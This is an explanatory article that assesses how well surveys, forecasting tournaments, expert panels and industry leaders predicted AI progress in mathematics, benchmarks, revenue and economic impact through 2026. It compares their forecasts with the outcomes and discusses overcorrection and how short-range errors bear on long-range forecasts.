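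VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 22 years. They expected it to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years. In December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

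The median forecast was 2054, about 30 years away, but AI succeeded in 2026, after 21 months. If the chance of success were the same every year, that median would imply about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. But researchers had also expected AI to need more than twenty years to produce ordinary publishable theorems, so bad luck on one or two famous problems doesn't convincingly explain the error.

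Better-informed people were also far off. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and work that requires new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

These results also complicate Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between steady work and new insights. They argued that a forecast based on computing power works only if AI needs no new insights. But if companies can get mathematical insights by running more and larger models, steady work produces some of the insights, and forecasters can't treat the two as separate.

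### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022 to forecast risks to humanity. Participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

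| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, although they had also thought these results unlikely. On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

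Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The superforecasters' caution usually serves them well, but it hurt their accuracy on AI because the field was moving fast. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, so the AI results don't show that specialists are generally better forecasters.

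Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

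The tournament's long-range AI forecasts can't be scored yet. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system that could pass a list of tests was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. Some answers will be awkward to score even when the time comes. In a survey after the tournament, the experts gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 10% chance that this would happen before 2100. Both can't be right, because the second period includes the first.

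### Forecasts for a year or two ahead

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run LEAP, a standing panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Many of its questions are about 2030 or later, but AI progress has already made some of them outdated. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected that by the end of 2030 AI would master FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers.

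Todd joined the panel that August and was more optimistic than most of its members. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above every group's average forecast. The score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

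The superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress more than experts did.

One of LEAP's best-known results, the disputed 23% for "rapid progress", will never cleanly measure how well the panel forecast AI progress. It predicts the share of panel members who will vote for that scenario in December 2030, not the chance that the scenario will happen, so the vote will show how well the members predicted one another. Members will also be choosing the closest of the scenarios on offer, which may still describe the world poorly.

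A separate survey shows that underestimation was not universal. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025. They had mostly come through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site about AI progress. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

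| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
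| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were almost exact, and the forecast for software faults was too high. On FrontierMath, these forecasters expected a higher score for 2025 than Todd later expected for 2026. Todd had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and his numbers were often halfway between the new trend and the old one.

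Revenue was the largest miss in dollar terms. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the more optimistic respondents also underestimated growth. They assumed revenue would triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have produced only $19.2 billion.

Another question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people. It became unanswerable within months, when OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April. Muehlhauser had warned that long-range forecasts are especially prone to this problem, because an agency may stop measuring a quantity reliably before the forecast comes due.

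### Cotra's forecast and its revision

In mid-January 2026, Cotra forecast AI's time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the length of software task it could complete half the time. The best model measured by mid-January had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because recent progress looked faster. She put the middle 60% of her probability between 15 and 40 hours.

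In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in early March that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

By November, METR's measurement had risen to 27 hours, close to Cotra's January median and far below her March revision. The comparison is inexact because METR had moved to new and harder tasks, on which a given model may have a shorter horizon. Progress did speed up, as Cotra thought, but one noisy measurement was weak grounds for raising the forecast fourfold. Forecasters who have just been too cautious can easily overcorrect.

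### Forecasts that held, and forecasts that ran too fast

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. This is a modest success, since predicting no change over two years is usually safe. Still, the small effect counts against the view that rapid benchmark gains would lead to economic growth almost at once.

The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate AI progress. Todd thinks they were only slightly early, and that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. His judgment fits some of them better than others. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In 2026 the leading models still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its staff. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May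 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period ends in 2030, and unemployment has not yet moved in a way that supports his forecast.

The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted faster progress overall than occurred, but it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is $225 billion, which now looks high, so he may have overcorrected.

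### From short-range errors to distant dates

Many of these misses share a cause. Better reasoning by language models raised scores in mathematics, programming and science together, so a forecaster who did not expect it was wrong on all three. In the tournament, a shared cause would reduce the experts' measured advantage over the superforecasters. If the four results in the table were independent, the probability of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 on the experts', making the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts. If the four results depended entirely on one cause, the probability of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, a ratio of less than four.

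It is also unclear how much an error in a short-range forecast should change a long-range one. Todd expected AI to need about five years to nearly complete FrontierMath, and it took about one. Suppose he had also forecast an economic transformation for 2040. If AI had jumped ahead by four years just once, the new date would be 2036. If everything were moving five times as fast as he expected, it would be 2028. If the transformation depended mainly on factories, laws and customers, the date might hardly move.

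Epoch AI gives a reason to expect this last problem. RE-Bench is meant to test skill at AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research projects can involve millions of lines of code. A model can therefore pass the human baseline without being able to do real research. However, the revenue figures show that customers were paying for AI much sooner than even these optimistic forecasters expected. Sales measure usefulness more directly than test scores do, although $100 billion a year is still less than 0.1% of world output.

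In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 forecast the year about as well as people who expected it later. In the tournament, too, short-range accuracy had almost no relation to views on long-range risk. Results so far therefore can't show whose long-range forecasts deserve the most weight, even though they have shown that many forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were bad.

The tournament's organisers planned to compare the same people's accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance. The AI experts gave it 9%, but only five of them answered.
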